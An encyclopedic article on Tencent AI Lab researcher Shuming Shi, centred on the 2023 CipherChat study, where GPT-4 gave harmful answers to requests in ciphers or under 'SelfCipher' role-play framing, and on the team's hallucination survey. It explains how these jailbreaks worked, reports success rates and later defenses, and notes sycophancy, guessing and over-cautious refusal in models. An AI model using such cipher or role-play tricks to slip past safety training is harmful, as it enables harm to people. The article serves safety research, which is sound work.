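# Shuming Shi of Tencent AI Lab: research on language-model hallucination and on safety training that fails on ciphers

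## Shuming Shi's career and his part in the Tencent papers

Shuming Shi (史树明) is a computer scientist who led research on natural language processing at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. His team became known in AI safety in 2023 through two papers on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, from August of that year, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers when the conversation was in cipher, although it refused such requests in plain language. The result mattered because companies relied on training models to refuse harmful requests. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, from September, surveyed the research on hallucination, meaning model output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text or established facts.

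### From web search to language models

Shi finished a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. His early research there was on keyword search over peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers hold pieces of the search index. He and his colleagues proposed a way to divide the index so that each query had to reach only a moderate number of machines.

He then spent about twelve years at Microsoft Research Asia. Webis' *Shuming Shi*, an author page in a bibliography of search research, lists several of his papers from 2009 and 2010. Two of them are on term proximity, and study how a search engine can favour pages where the query words appear close together and still return its best results quickly. One of these papers proposed indexing pairs of words as well as single words. Later at Microsoft, he moved towards text understanding and knowledge mining, the extraction of facts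 and relations from large bodies of text.

According to *Shuming Shi*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org, Shi worked at Microsoft from August 2004 to July 2016. He then worked briefly at Alibaba as a senior staff engineer on chatbots, and has been at Tencent AI Lab since October 2016 as principal researcher and head of the NLP Center. Only that profile gives the months, the Alibaba job and the title of head. The rest has better support. *Shuming Shi 0001*, his entry in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists his 2004 doctorate, Microsoft Research Asia as a former employer and Tencent AI Lab as his current one. His undated home page, *Shuming Shi*, lists his posts as principal researcher at Tencent and research director of the lab.

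According to Tencent AI Lab's *Natural Language Processing (NLP) Research*, the lab's language research covered text understanding, text generation, dialogue and machine translation. Shi is an author of papers in all four areas. He is also credited on a tool for labelling the people, places and things in a text, a writing assistant, and a system that predicts which side will win a match of Honor of Kings, a popular mobile game. The CSAuthors page *Shuming Shi* counts at least 211 papers between 2004 and 2025, few of which concerned safety before 2023.

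### His present position

It is unclear whether Shi still holds the Tencent post. The journal version of the hallucination survey, published in December 2025, lists his affiliation as Tencent AI Lab. That listing may be out of date, because the team wrote the first version in 2023 and authors often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work.

The ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, has an author page for Shuming Shi that lists the Tencent papers alongside three papers from 2025 and 2026 written with Shiguo Lian and his colleagues. Two of the three state where their authors worked, and neither mentions Tencent. *DAST*, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents a method for making models write less on easy problems. It places its Shuming Shi at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom and names him as a corresponding author alongside Lian. *Fuzzy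 Reasoning Chain (FRC)*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives China Unicom and Southwest Petroleum University as its authors' institutions.

Shi may have moved to China Unicom by early 2025. Three papers list a Shuming Shi there, and both the field and his senior place near the end of the author list fit. But dblp has a separate entry for another Shuming Shi, who works on transport at Jilin University, and an archive can easily merge two people with the same name. CSAuthors lists only one 2025 paper, on machine translation. It omits the China Unicom papers, but this is weak evidence that they aren't his, because it also omits a 2025 conference paper that is certainly by the Tencent team. Until there is evidence that the two are the same person, the three papers should not count as his.

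Tencent has meanwhile reorganized its work on language models. Its main models are called Hunyuan, and Huang (黄, 2026), in *腾讯再调内部AI架构*, reports that in the first half of 2025 the company set up separate Hunyuan departments for language models and for multimodal models, which also handle images, sound and video. On 23 July 2026 it merged them into a single Foundation Model Department under its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. Yao had run the language-model department since December 2025, according to Zheng (郑, 2026) in *腾讯混元合并多模态与大语言模型部门*. In September, TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reported a new head for the multimodal side. Huang and Zheng mention neither Shi nor Tencent AI Lab, so it is unclear from their accounts what became of the group that produced the 2023 papers.

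### Who wrote the two papers

On computer science papers, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a student, and the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. The corresponding author is responsible for the paper after publication and has often directed the project. Many of the Tencent papers have an intern as first author.

The survey has fifteen authors. Yue Zhang is first, Shi is last, and Leyang Cui is the corresponding author. Shi is sixth of seven authors on the cipher paper. Youliang Yuan is first, and Zhaopeng Tu, who worked on machine translation at the lab, is last. The corresponding author is Pinjia He, an academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The last author is usually taken to be the project's supervisor, a reading that applies to Shi only on the survey.

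The two papers also came from different groups of collaborators within the lab, linked by Shi, as one would expect of the person running the department. Four of the cipher paper's authors (Tu, Wenxiang Jiao, Wenxuan Wang and Jen-tse Huang) had worked with him in 2022 on a system for translating African languages. Cui, Wei Bi and Enbo Zhao, from the survey, worked with him on correcting grammatical errors.

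His publication record suggests the same. dblp lists 36 preprints under his name for 2023, or three a month, which is too many for one person to do the detailed work on each. From 2022 to 2024 he was first author on only two projects, the writing assistant Effidit and Inferflow, a program for running language models efficiently. If author order is any guide, his hands-on work in those years was on software tools.

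Shi's place on the author list shows that he was willing to put his name to the result, and as head of the group he probably also had a say in whether people spent time on it. It is much weaker evidence of what he believes. Readers cannot tell from it whether he chose the subject, wrote any given sentence, or would personally defend a title as bold as *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. The claims in both papers belong to their teams. On his own home page, Shi lists his interests as large language models, knowledge mining, and natural language understanding and generation, but does not mention safety.

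The group returned to trustworthiness several times. In *Rethink Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing* (2022), Lingfeng Shen and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data to make a model misjudge certain texts. They argued that the least conspicuous attacks looked stronger than they were because much of their measured success did not come from the trigger. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Tian Liang and colleagues had copies of a model argue with each other before a judge, because a model reviewing its own work tends to keep its first answer. In *Reasons to Reject?* (2024), Xu, Cai and colleagues trained models on written criticism of their answers instead of numerical scores. With only 1,317 such judgments, a 13-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter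 one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. In other papers, the group worked on reducing models' false statements and on detecting machine-written text.

### How a language model picks its words and learns to refuse

An LLM reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands or more, and turns the scores into probabilities:

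p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and starts again, and no step checks whether the sentence is true. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible: Canberra with a score of 3, Sydney with 2 and Melbourne with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, so with random drawing the model would answer "Sydney" about one time in four. At a temperature of 0.5, it would do so about 12% of the time.

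The scores come mostly from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in a huge corpus from the ones before it, and the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the text continues with "Canberra" and 1.35 if it continues with "Sydney". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average penalty. Because the target is always what people wrote, training on a mistake that many people make in print raises the probability the model gives to that mistake.

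After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, as an exam paper would. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example instructions paired with good answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but it usually applies only to the tokens of the answer.

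Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a score, called the reward. The developers then train the LLM to produce answers with a high reward. In the standard version they maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward for answer y to request x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to it before this stage began. The second term, weighted by β, is a charge for drifting away from the earlier model. Without it, training tends to find odd answers that score well and read badly.

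Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses the same methods as the rest of fine-tuning. Developers add harmful requests paired with refusals to the SFT examples, and in RLHF the raters prefer refusals to compliance. After this training, a model asked for help building a weapon is very likely to produce the opening words of a refusal, and once it has, it tends to complete the refusal.

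A refusal is thus a matter of probability, like everything else the model writes, and the model learns it from a set of examples that is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. Developers can add a separate filter to check the model's inputs or outputs, but safety training does not give the model a rule that always holds. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training was meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks rely on role-play or on long, misleading instructions. Others put the request in a form, such as a cipher, that the model can read because of its pretraining but that rarely appears in the examples it learned refusals from.

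## The 2023 finding that GPT-4's safety training failed on ciphers

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, measured how often GPT-4 answered encoded harmful requests that it refused in ordinary language. In their test, CipherChat, they conversed with the model in a cipher or a computer character encoding and decoded its replies. They argued that safety training does not carry over to codes because developers do it mainly in natural languages such as English.

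### How the team ran the test

The team tested the June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo ("Turbo" below). They took test items from an existing Chinese safety benchmark, removed those that made sense only in China, and kept 199 in each of 11 domains, or 2,189 in all. They translated the set into English by machine and corrected the translation by hand. Both models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model output the most likely token at each step.

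GPT-4 also classified each reply as harmful or not, and the team reported the unsafety rate, the share of all responses it marked unsafe. Because a model may be unreliable when grading its own answers, two human annotators checked samples of 50 replies in the crimes domain. GPT-4 agreed with them 96.3% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at 79.2%, for Turbo's replies in one English encoding. The team did not run this check in the other ten domains, some of which call for finer judgement.

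The domains also differ in what counts as an unsafe answer. The crimes domain is closest to what people usually mean by a jailbreak, since many of its items ask for help with something illegal. In the insult and mental-health domains, many items are everyday complaints or worries, and the harm is a cruel or careless reply. The paper's highest rates of unsafe answers, close to 100%, were for insults, mental health and unfairness, while the rates for privacy were lower. The high rates show that training failed to stop GPT-4 from being nasty in these conversations, but they are weak evidence of whether it would hand over dangerous information.

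### The results

Averaged across all domains, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time with the most effective English cipher and 45.2% with the most effective Chinese one. Turbo's rates were 23.7% and 17.4%.

The most surprising results came from SelfCipher, a condition in which the team told the model that a cipher was in use but kept all the text in ordinary language. In the crimes domain, the unsafety rate in English was 70.9% for GPT-4 and 38.2% for Turbo. In Chinese, the rates were 53.3% and 35.7%.

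GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers when the team gave it the same crime prompts in plain language. In a stricter control, they kept some of the surrounding text from the cipher tests but removed any mention of a cipher. GPT-4's unsafe-answer rate was then 1.0% in English and 0.5% in Chinese, so the surrounding text alone does not explain the effect.

The code does not fully explain the harmful answers. Part of the surrounding text encouraged them, and the team also ran the test with a harmless version of that part. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers then fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in one English encoding, but only to 39.7% and 25.6% in two other English ciphers, still far above the plain-language rate. The code seems to account for much of the harmful output in those two ciphers.

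### The argument in the title

Yuan and colleagues took their title from the difference in ability between GPT-4 and Turbo. GPT-4 was better at reading codes and following instructions, so it could act on requests that Turbo could not understand. If its safety training did not cover those requests, each new skill would give people another way around its refusals. The team saw this as a hazard of "increasingly large and powerful models".

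Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had made much the same argument a month earlier in *Jailbroken* (2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, in which a model gains abilities in pretraining, such as reading encoded text, that its safety training does not cover. Yuan and colleagues cite this idea and describe their own results as confirming and extending it.

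Wei and colleagues had also compared the same two models by encoding 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. In one encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and refused the rest. Turbo gave harmful answers to 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoding. They concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity".

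Neither team could see OpenAI's training data, so the evidence for mismatched generalization was indirect. The explanation was still a hypothesis in 2025, when *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* called it prominent and described the specific reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood.

### Was GPT-4 really less safe than Turbo?

The title can mean two things. The first is that a person using a cipher in 2023 would have got more harmful answers from GPT-4 than from Turbo, which the averages support. The second is that GPT-4's safety training carried over to ciphers less well than Turbo's did. The unsafety rate cannot settle this, because it is measured over all responses, including garbled or irrelevant ones, and not only those where the model understood the request.

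Turbo produced many of those. Human annotators checked samples of 50 replies in the crimes domain and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the query. In the English encoding where GPT-4's unsafety rate was 68.3%, only 48% of Turbo's replies were valid, compared with 100% of GPT-4's. Dividing the unsafety rate by the share of valid replies gives a rough estimate of how often each model was unsafe when it managed to answer. The table gives this estimate for every condition in the crimes domain where both models produced valid replies and the team reported both rates.

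| Condition | Turbo: valid | Turbo: unsafe, all replies | Turbo: unsafe, valid replies | GPT-4: valid | GPT-4: unsafe, all replies | GPT-4: unsafe, valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English encoding | 48% | 37.2% | about 78% | 100% | 68.3% | about 68% |
| Chinese encoding A | 52% | 39.2% | about 75% | 98% | 46.2% | about 47% |
| Chinese encoding B | 72% | 26.6% | about 37% | 98% | 10.7% | about 11% |
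| SelfCipher, English | 100% | 38.2% | about 38% | 96% | 70.9% | about 74% |
| SelfCipher, Chinese | 100% | 35.7% | about 36% | 100% | 53.3% | about 53% |

After the correction, Turbo is the less safe model in all three real encodings. In Chinese encoding B, it was less safe even before.

This rough calculation assumes that the judge never marked an invalid reply unsafe and that 50 replies represent the whole set. The English result is the least certain. With a sample of 50, the margin of error on Turbo's 48% valid share is about 14 percentage points either way, and if the true share were above about 54%, GPT-4 would again be the less safe model. On 100 harmless instructions in the same encoding, 59% of Turbo's replies were valid, which would put its unsafe rate at 63%, slightly below GPT-4's. The judge was also least accurate on these replies. The reversal in Chinese encoding A is much more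 certain, since the valid share would have to be about 83% to undo it.

The test with harmless surrounding text supports the same conclusion. Turbo's rates in the three encodings were 22.6%, 43.7% and 13.6%, while GPT-4's were 2.0%, 1.5% and 1.0%. GPT-4 was much safer than Turbo when the surrounding text didn't push them towards harmful answers. Its refusals probably carried over to these encodings to some extent, and harmful surrounding text then overrode them.

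Results for other companies' models also count against a simple link between capability and danger. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies 96% of the time in the English encoding in the table, and none were unsafe. Its unsafety rate under SelfCipher was 6%, compared with 70% for Falcon-Chat, a 180-billion-parameter model that could not use the encoding at all. The samples were small, but they suggest that how a company trained its model mattered at least as much as the model's capability.

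The broader argument holds in a weaker form. In two English ciphers, Turbo gave no valid replies, while GPT-4's unsafety rates were 55.3% and 73.4%. Here GPT-4's extra ability created a risk that Turbo did not pose, but Turbo was safe in those ciphers only because it could not read them.

### Does GPT-4 have a "secret cipher"?

SelfCipher, which uses no cipher, is the only condition in the table where GPT-4 does worse than the other model after the correction, because nearly all of both models' replies were valid. It is therefore the best evidence for the paper's title.

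Yuan and colleagues suggested that LLMs have a "secret cipher" that mentioning a cipher brings out. They took the idea from earlier work that claimed to find a "secret language" in smaller language models. As evidence, they showed that GPT-4 would exchange strings of scrambled letters and symbols under the SelfCipher instructions. When they replaced the reference to a cipher with the name of an ordinary language and left the other instructions unchanged, GPT-4's unsafety rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0% in English and from 53.3% to 9.6% in Chinese.

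That experiment shows that mentioning a cipher matters a great deal, but not that the model is using one. Role play is a simpler explanation. The instructions set up a pretend situation in which the usual rules seem not to apply, and the model responds accordingly. The team's abstract describes SelfCipher as using role play. In a printed example, they also found that a made-up word worked in place of "cipher", and a model cannot have learned a code from pretraining under a name that does not exist. The harmful answers were also in plain English or Chinese, so they contain no hidden code to explain.

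The role-play explanation does not fit well with SelfCipher working much better on GPT-4 than on Turbo, because Wei and colleagues found that role-play jailbreaks worked better on Turbo. One popular example drew harmful answers to 97% of requests from Turbo and 75% from GPT-4. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against role-play scripts that were already circulating online, which would not have included SelfCipher. GPT-4 may also have followed SelfCipher's unusual instructions more closely, which is how Yuan and colleagues explain GPT-4's higher rates in general.

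Claude's results fit the role-play explanation better. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every request in their role-play attacks. Its successor, Claude 2, was among the models that best resisted SelfCipher.

If SelfCipher is role play, it is an example of competing objectives more than of mismatched generalization. GPT-4 had extensive training in refusing harmful requests in plain English, but it answered these because the surrounding instructions influenced it more than that training did.

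### Reception and later tests

The team presented *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and the final version appeared in the proceedings (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). In the ethics statement, the team defends publishing the method in full and does not mention warning OpenAI. Wei and colleagues had shared their findings with OpenAI and Anthropic beforehand and withheld the exact wording of their strongest attacks.

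Other researchers soon made encoded requests a routine part of safety testing. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, wrote 440 unsafe instructions, ten on each of 44 topics, and rewrote each in 20 ways. They drew these variations, which include encodings, dialects, misspellings, persuasion and translation, from earlier studies such as the cipher paper. They tested more than 50 models and found that refusals varied a good deal with the form of the request. Ciphers are one case of a wider problem, in which a model refuses a request in one form and answers it in another. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) describes how a prompt in another language can also get past refusals that work in English.

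A more serious challenge to the 2023 numbers came from research on how to score jailbreaks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that researchers often count a jailbreak as a success when the model merely fails to refuse, even if the answer is useless. Their own score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer scores close to zero, just as a refusal does. They compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching the reply for typical refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an earlier method that used GPT-4 as the judge overstated it by 0.21. Their own method was off by 0.01.

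They also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer without them. They then applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. Unusual encodings seemed especially likely to have this effect.

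Some of this criticism applies to CipherChat. Its judge decided whether a reply was harmful, so an unpleasant but useless reply counted as much as working instructions. The human check does not solve this because the annotators also rated safety, not usefulness. But the judge did more than search for refusals, and the cipher team had tested whether their method damaged the models' ability. On the 100 harmless instructions, GPT-4 succeeded 99% of the time under SelfCipher, 84% in another cipher and 98% in the English encoding from the table. Turbo succeeded only 37% of the time in that English encoding. These were easy tasks, so GPT-4 may have lost more on hard ones, but its harmful answers in 2023 were probably not just noise. More recently, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can still change the conclusion about whether a jailbreak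 works.

The most direct follow-up, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025), tested how well five newer models decoded harmless and harmful texts in nine ciphers. The models could decode only ciphers that are common in pretraining data, as Yuan and colleagues had suggested. Averaged over the four easiest ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 48%, 42% and 47%.

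Claude was the best decoder of the five and also refused the most, contrary to what the 2023 title suggests. Maskey and colleagues treat its refusals to decode harmful instructions as excessive caution, because decoding an instruction is not the same as carrying it out. GPT-4o had the opposite problem, since it reproduced harmful answers almost as readily as harmless text. They conclude that models able to read ciphers are still either too cautious or not cautious enough.

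### Can safety training catch up?

Yuan and colleagues proposed including enciphered examples in safety training. This should help with the ciphers in the examples, but Wei and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that it would be enough. Claude v1.3 resisted all their role-play attacks, but at least one of their other methods succeeded for each of the 32 requests. There are also far too many possible encodings to train on each one.

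A better remedy would get the model to apply knowledge it already has. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* offers some evidence that this is possible. The researchers had models with ordinary refusal training produce several answers to unfamiliar attacks, then picked the best. Safety improved markedly as the number of answers rose. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed to refuse, but did not use it reliably on the first try.

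OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train for this. OpenAI starts with a model that reasons in writing before it answers and has had no safety training. It adds the relevant safety policy to the prompts, collects examples in which the model reasons about that policy, and then removes the policy from the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

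In OpenAI's main example, a user sends an encoded request. The o1 model decodes it in its reasoning, identifies an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses. This suggests why reasoning could close the gap that CipherChat exposed. GPT-4 had to start answering while the request was still in code. A reasoning model can first use the same decoding skill that made GPT-4 vulnerable to turn the request into plain language, where its safety training applies.

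OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar situations. But a single worked example does not give a success rate for ciphers. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that these tests used jailbreaks designed for models that did not reason this way, and that new ones would follow. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies the unsafe behaviour of models trained this way and attributes it to their base models.

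Anthropic added protection outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter less capable than the model would miss encoded text because it could not read the code. An answer can also look harmless to a filter that does not see the question, so the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, to counter attempts to disguise harmful content. It also uses probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. In principle, these could recognise a harmful request that the model has decoded, even if the text looks like nonsense. Anthropic's researchers describe the system as practical for everyday use, but list training the models themselves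 to resist disguised requests as future work.

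## The hallucination survey, from 2023 preprint to 2025 journal article

The leading explanation for the cipher results is that GPT-4 learned to read codes in pretraining and its safety training never covered them. In their survey of hallucination, the Tencent team describe the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions whose answers it never learned.

Zhang, Li and colleagues posted *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* as a preprint in September 2023. The journal *Computational Linguistics* received it on 4 September 2024 and accepted a revised text on 12 June 2025. The published article (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears on pages 1373 to 1418 of issue 51(4). Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already cited the preprint in November 2023, in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still cited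 it two years later. The team's online reading list on GitHub has 1,082 stars, according to SourcePulse's *llm-hallucination-survey*.

The journal version covers models and tests from 2024, such as GPT-4o and SimpleQA, which the first version cannot have included, but its examples of ChatGPT's mistakes still date from July 2023. The four causes it lists already appear in a January 2024 summary by Cui, the paper's corresponding author. The definition of factual hallucination seems to have widened since that summary, which described it as content "not faithful to established world knowledge". The journal version also includes content that such knowledge cannot verify. Cui probably wasn't just shortening the definition, because his other two match the journal's wording.

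### Three kinds of hallucination

Before LLMs, researchers mostly used "hallucination" for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text, such as a document to translate or summarise. Zhang and colleagues argue that the word now covers more, and they classify hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

- **Input-conflicting** output departs from what the user supplied. Asked to summarise a passage about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, a model writes about "Lucas".
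- **Context-conflicting** output contradicts the model's own earlier text. A model describing the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor.
- **Fact-conflicting** output contradicts established knowledge. Asked for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, a model names Urraca of Castile, when the answer is Dulce of Barcelona.

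A statement can be true and still conflict with the input. The team gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention. The team counts this answer as a hallucination whether or not the mentor went there.

Unverifiable statements are harder to classify. The team count them all as fact-conflicting to keep the standard clear, and acknowledge that many researchers disagree. A plausible idea for a research paper, for example, can't be checked yet, and they accept that such output isn't always harmful. The drawback is that the label no longer implies a mistake. A model's measured hallucination rate would also depend on how much the checker could look up.

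Huang and colleagues use two categories, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality corresponds to the fact-conflicting type, and faithfulness covers roughly the other two. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a later survey, repeats the three-way split but credits it to different researchers. It also describes an older division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Because that division already included unverifiable content, counting such content as hallucination is a return to earlier practice.

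In December 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a single definition, under which a hallucination is an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output. The "world" can be a document, a conversation or a body of facts, so the three types become one error measured against three references. This definition is simpler, but the three-way split is more useful for checking an answer because it shows where to look.

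### Why models hallucinate

Zhang and colleagues focus on fact-conflicting hallucinations, which they consider the most damaging in practice and the hardest to check, because no single authoritative source covers everything a user might ask. They trace these hallucinations to four causes.

A model may lack the relevant knowledge or have learned something false. Web text contains outdated and invented claims, and models do poorly on facts about less popular subjects. They can also make a false claim because its words often appear together. The Afonso error may be an example, because Urraca of Castile was his wife.

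Models are also often overconfident. They can judge their own answers to some extent, but very large models can be about as confident when wrong as when right. In one test, GPT-4 did much worse than people at recognising questions that have no known answer.

Fine-tuning can make this worse. If the example answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. The team cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which models eventually learned the new facts but also hallucinated more. RLHF can also cause sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth, because raters tend to prefer answers that match their views.

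The last cause is that models write one token at a time. If a random draw produces a false word, as with "Sydney" in the earlier example, the model has to continue from that mistake. Researchers have found that models sometimes generate text that supports an early error, even though they can identify the error when asked about it separately. This is called snowballing.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame tests that reward guessing, a cause not on this list. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models for such tests will get models that guess.

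The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. The remedy for overconfidence is to make a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. If the scoring rewards guessing, however, even a perfectly calibrated model will keep guessing until someone changes the scoring.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The survey presents remedies by stage, from pretraining to use. In pretraining, developers can clean the data. The two trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2 are too many to check by hand, so developers rely on simple automatic filters and give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues think better filters are worth pursuing.

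The supervised fine-tuning datasets the team lists contain between 1,000 and 210,000 examples each, few enough for people to check. The team looked through some widely used machine-written sets, including Alpaca, and found a considerable number of hallucinated answers.

Another obvious step is to add training examples in which the right response is "Sorry, I don't know". The team observed that models trained on such examples learn to decline some questions, but they argue that the habit carries over poorly to questions unlike the ones in training. They also point out that the people writing the examples don't know where the model's knowledge ends, so an "I don't know" reflects the annotator's ignorance rather than the model's. A model trained this way could learn to decline questions it can answer.

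The objection about annotators is sound, but it applies only when people choose which questions get an "I don't know". *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) based that choice on the model's own answers. In one version of the method, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, kept the correct ones as training examples and replaced each wrong one with an admission of ignorance. A question the model got right nine times out of ten therefore produced nine answers and one "I don't know". They also reported that the resulting honesty carried over to other question-answering tasks, which counts against the objection about unfamiliar questions, though only within question answering. The Tencent group also worked on matching training data to a model's knowledge.

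Zhang and colleagues prefer to teach abstention by reinforcement learning. The model learns its own knowledge boundary from rewards and penalties for its answers, so annotators don't have to guess it. They expect this to generalise better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to need less human labelling, but they cite no experiment that compares the two methods directly. They report that OpenAI used synthetic hallucination data to train GPT-4's reward model and that GPT-4's accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from about 30% to 60%. That result shows that reinforcement learning can help, but not that SFT would have done worse. Assigning the rewards also requires knowing the right answers.

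Labelling cost has remained a concern for both approaches. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) write that training a model to be honest across many subjects requires costly, large-scale labelling. They instead first draw out the model's internal confidence, then correct it against known answers.

The team also warn that reinforcement learning can make a model too cautious. In their example, ChatGPT described *The Only Thing*, also known as *Four Flaming Days*, as a drama, but when asked for its genre, replied that it knew of no such film. They take this as a refusal to give an answer it already had. But the film is a silent picture from 1925, and ChatGPT had described a generic story about a woman called Emily returning to her hometown. It may have guessed "drama" and been right, so the example is better evidence of inconsistency than of caution.

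### What the reward table implies

The team reproduce a reward scheme from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. A correct answer scores 1 if the model states it plainly and 0.5 if it hedges. "I don't know" scores 0. A wrong answer scores −2 if hedged and −4 if stated plainly.

Zhang and colleagues do not work out what these numbers would teach a model, but the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The average rewards are

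plain answer: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

hedged answer: 0.5p − 2(1 − p) = 2.5p − 2

A hedged answer is always worth exactly half as much as a plain one, and both are worth nothing at p = 0.8.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |

Under the team's scheme, a model with well-calibrated confidence should answer plainly when that confidence is above 80% and say "I don't know" when it is below. Hedging is never strictly the best choice. This fits poorly with the team's presentation of the scheme as a way to encourage models to express uncertainty. It also discourages sharing useful information, which a person who is 70% sure usually has.

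Reducing the penalty for a hedged wrong answer from 2 points to 1 would fix this, making hedging the best choice when the chance of being right is between about 67% and 86%. The table is only an illustration, and a real model estimates its chances imperfectly, but it shows how much the exact numbers matter. In general, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, that threshold is zero, which is the situation Kalai and colleagues criticize. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold in the question and set the penalty to match.

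### Remedies while the model is in use

Most of the work the survey covers deals with models that are already trained, because changing how people use a model takes fewer resources than retraining it.

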